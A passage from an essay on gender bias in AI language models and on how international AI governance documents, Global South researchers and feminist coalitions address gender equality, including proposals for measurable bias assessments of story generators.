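The study is therefore weak evidence that cultural diversity makes models more sexist. But it shows that some questions allow no comfortable compromise between local opinion and equality. A model that matched Tajik opinion on wife-beating would fail by both Okin's standard and Khader's, since people can oppose wife-beating without believing in individualism. Opposing it also doesn't mean favoring Western values, because the African, Arab and Southeast Asian charters all include commitments to equality.

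Zhou and colleagues suggest training models to follow written principles drawn from human rights, a method known as constitutional AI, but think it may only partly solve the problem. Somebody still has to write the principles and decide how they apply to a story about a cook.

### What global AI rules say about gender

Governments have already agreed on several sets of principles. In *The Gender Code*, Cupać (2025) reviewed the main international documents and found that newer ones tend to address gender more explicitly, though not consistently.

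| Document | Legally binding? | What it says about gender |
|---|---|---|
| OECD recommendation (2019, amended 2024) | No | Mentions it once, among inequalities to reduce |
| G20 statement and AI principles (2019) | No | Repeats the OECD's wording and calls for better digital access and skills for women |
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | No | Has a separate policy area covering stereotypes, pay gaps and women's part in developing AI |
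| G7 Hiroshima principles and code (2023) | No | Doesn't mention it |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes | Names gender equality as an aim and sets stricter rules for areas such as hiring and education |
| Council of Europe convention (opened for signature in 2024) | Yes, for countries that ratify it | Requires measures to ensure that AI activities respect gender equality |

None of these would do much about the Hindi story. UNESCO's recommendation comes closest. It says AI should not perpetuate gender stereotypes and applies to all 194 member states, but no one can enforce it. The EU's strictest rules cover systems that affect matters such as jobs and public services, which normally excludes story generators.

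Cupać finds that enforcement is generally weak and that most of the documents ignore intersectionality. Cupać proposes mandatory assessments of how a system affects people who face several kinds of disadvantage, along with audits and independent regulators that can impose penalties. Cupać also calls for a workable balance between universal principles of gender equality and respect for local culture. This proposal is sensible, but it doesn't specify who should decide when the two conflict.

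Later agreements may be weaker than earlier ones. In *Put Women at the Center of Global AI Governance* (2026), Bama Athreya criticises the technology principles from a G20 meeting under the American presidency in 2026 because they are voluntary and don't address harms. Athreya wants binding rules and considers Brazil's draft AI law a possible model, since it includes a right to have illegal or abusive discriminatory bias corrected. Cupać also warns that opposition to gender equality is growing in many countries and within the UN and the EU.

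### Who represents the global South?

At a 2023 event on AI ethics, someone asked, "Who will represent the Global South at the AI policy table?" Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) open *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?* with this question and doubt that anyone can represent the Global South. They interviewed 20 AI ethics researchers and practitioners about the term. A South African participant said of China and South Africa that "their Global South and our Global South is not the same". A Black Brazilian participant said that Black Brazilians often have more in common with lower castes in India than with white elites in São Paulo.

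Being included in a discussion can also be limiting. An Ethiopian participant recalled a panel whose moderator kept asking about AI regulation "in Africa", although the continent has more than 50 countries and no common regulation. He wanted people to treat him as an expert in his own field. A Nigerian participant explained that he might care about privacy for his mother, siblings and neighbours as well as himself. Khader's criticism of individualism is useful here because a law about individual consent could easily miss such concerns.

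Radiya-Dixit and Christin recommend that researchers name the places and communities they mean, and use specific theories, such as anti-caste thought, when looking for connections between them. They also want research funding that doesn't depend on American companies and institutions. One interviewee said that a funder had rejected machine translation researchers in Mali, while a researcher from London got money from the Gates Foundation to collect the data. The recommendations are addressed to a profession, and no government or company has to follow them. The interviews also leave out some of the people the paper is concerned about, since all 20 interviewees spoke English and 15 had doctorates.

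Feminist organisations have made more direct demands. In July 2026 the Gender in Digital Coalition, a global group, published *Feminist Guiding Principles and Commitments for Global AI Governance*, which calls on governments to put gender equality and human rights at the centre of AI governance. Each principle comes with commitments and recommendations for governments. The coalition timed the paper for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, planned for 6 and 7 July in Geneva.

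A few weeks earlier, one member, the Alliance for Universal Digital Rights (AUDRi), had listed its and its partners' requests in *Centering gender equality in AI* (2026). They asked for compulsory gender impact assessments before and after a system's release, and for governments to consider suspending high-risk systems that lack safeguards. They also wanted civil society groups to have speaking rights in the main sessions, and affected communities to speak first.

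Their clearest success came before the Geneva meeting. The UN's Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted in 2024, contains a separate commitment on gender equality, and AUDRi credits the coalition's campaigning for it. The compact isn't legally binding. AUDRi also reports that an official consultation in April 2026 produced a document very close to the coalition's own proposals, but the coalition was one of the hosts, which makes the result less impressive.

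Giving feminist organisations speaking rights doesn't settle whom they speak for, and Herr had the same worry about earlier networks. Huang, Arora and Zarzycka (2026) recognise part of this problem in *Geographies of Hope*, where they say that AI governance treats Western values as universal and neglects conflicts within the South, including those between men and women.

Huang and colleagues studied policies on sexual deepfakes in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and their proposals include giving communities collective rights over their data. Okin would ask who exercises those rights. Community leaders who control what happens to a faked picture of a young woman may care more about her family's reputation than about her. Huang and colleagues also ask for policies that put survivors first, and here the survivor's wishes should come before the community's.

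Others think these proposals don't go far enough. Aditi Pillai argues in Bot Populi's *From Pipe Dream to Pipelines* (2026) that feminist AI in the Global South must also deal with energy grids, intellectual property, trade law and the ownership of computing power. For example, a cooperative in Nairobi that trains a Swahili model on rented American servers still depends on the server owner's prices and terms.

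### Are these demands too general to test?

A sceptic could reply that nobody can test whether a government has made gender equality "a structural foundation" of AI governance, and that no set of stories about cooks would show whether it had. Cupać partly agrees, since the review finds that general statements about fairness are unlikely to change practice without detailed instructions.

The objection applies to some demands much more than others. Anyone can check whether a company assessed its system before release, whether it published the results and whether civil society groups spoke in the main session. The coalition asks for indicators and ways to hold governments to account. The A+ Alliance's *What is gender-responsive AI governance?* gives the best argument for starting with such requirements, which is that gender bias persists in automated systems because no one has to measure it.

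An assessment could be specific without settling the dispute over values. For the Hindi story generator, a company could produce 1,000 stories about cooks and publish how many of the cooks are women, how many are paid and how many control their own money. It could then ask several groups of readers, including domestic workers and lower-caste women, which stories demean the cook and why. If the groups disagreed, it would report each group's answers separately instead of averaging them.

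The company would still choose how many female cooks there should be, but it would have to state that target and defend it in public. It might publish the figures every year and change nothing, which is why Cupać and the A+ Alliance both want enforceable rules.

Researchers could also test the demand for representation by giving the same stories to two panels, one made up of the company's usual reviewers and the other chosen by local women's groups, and comparing the problems they found. If the second panel found nothing new, the case for including such groups would depend on fairness alone. If it noticed, say, that every cook had an upper-caste name, the company would learn of a problem its own checklist had missed.
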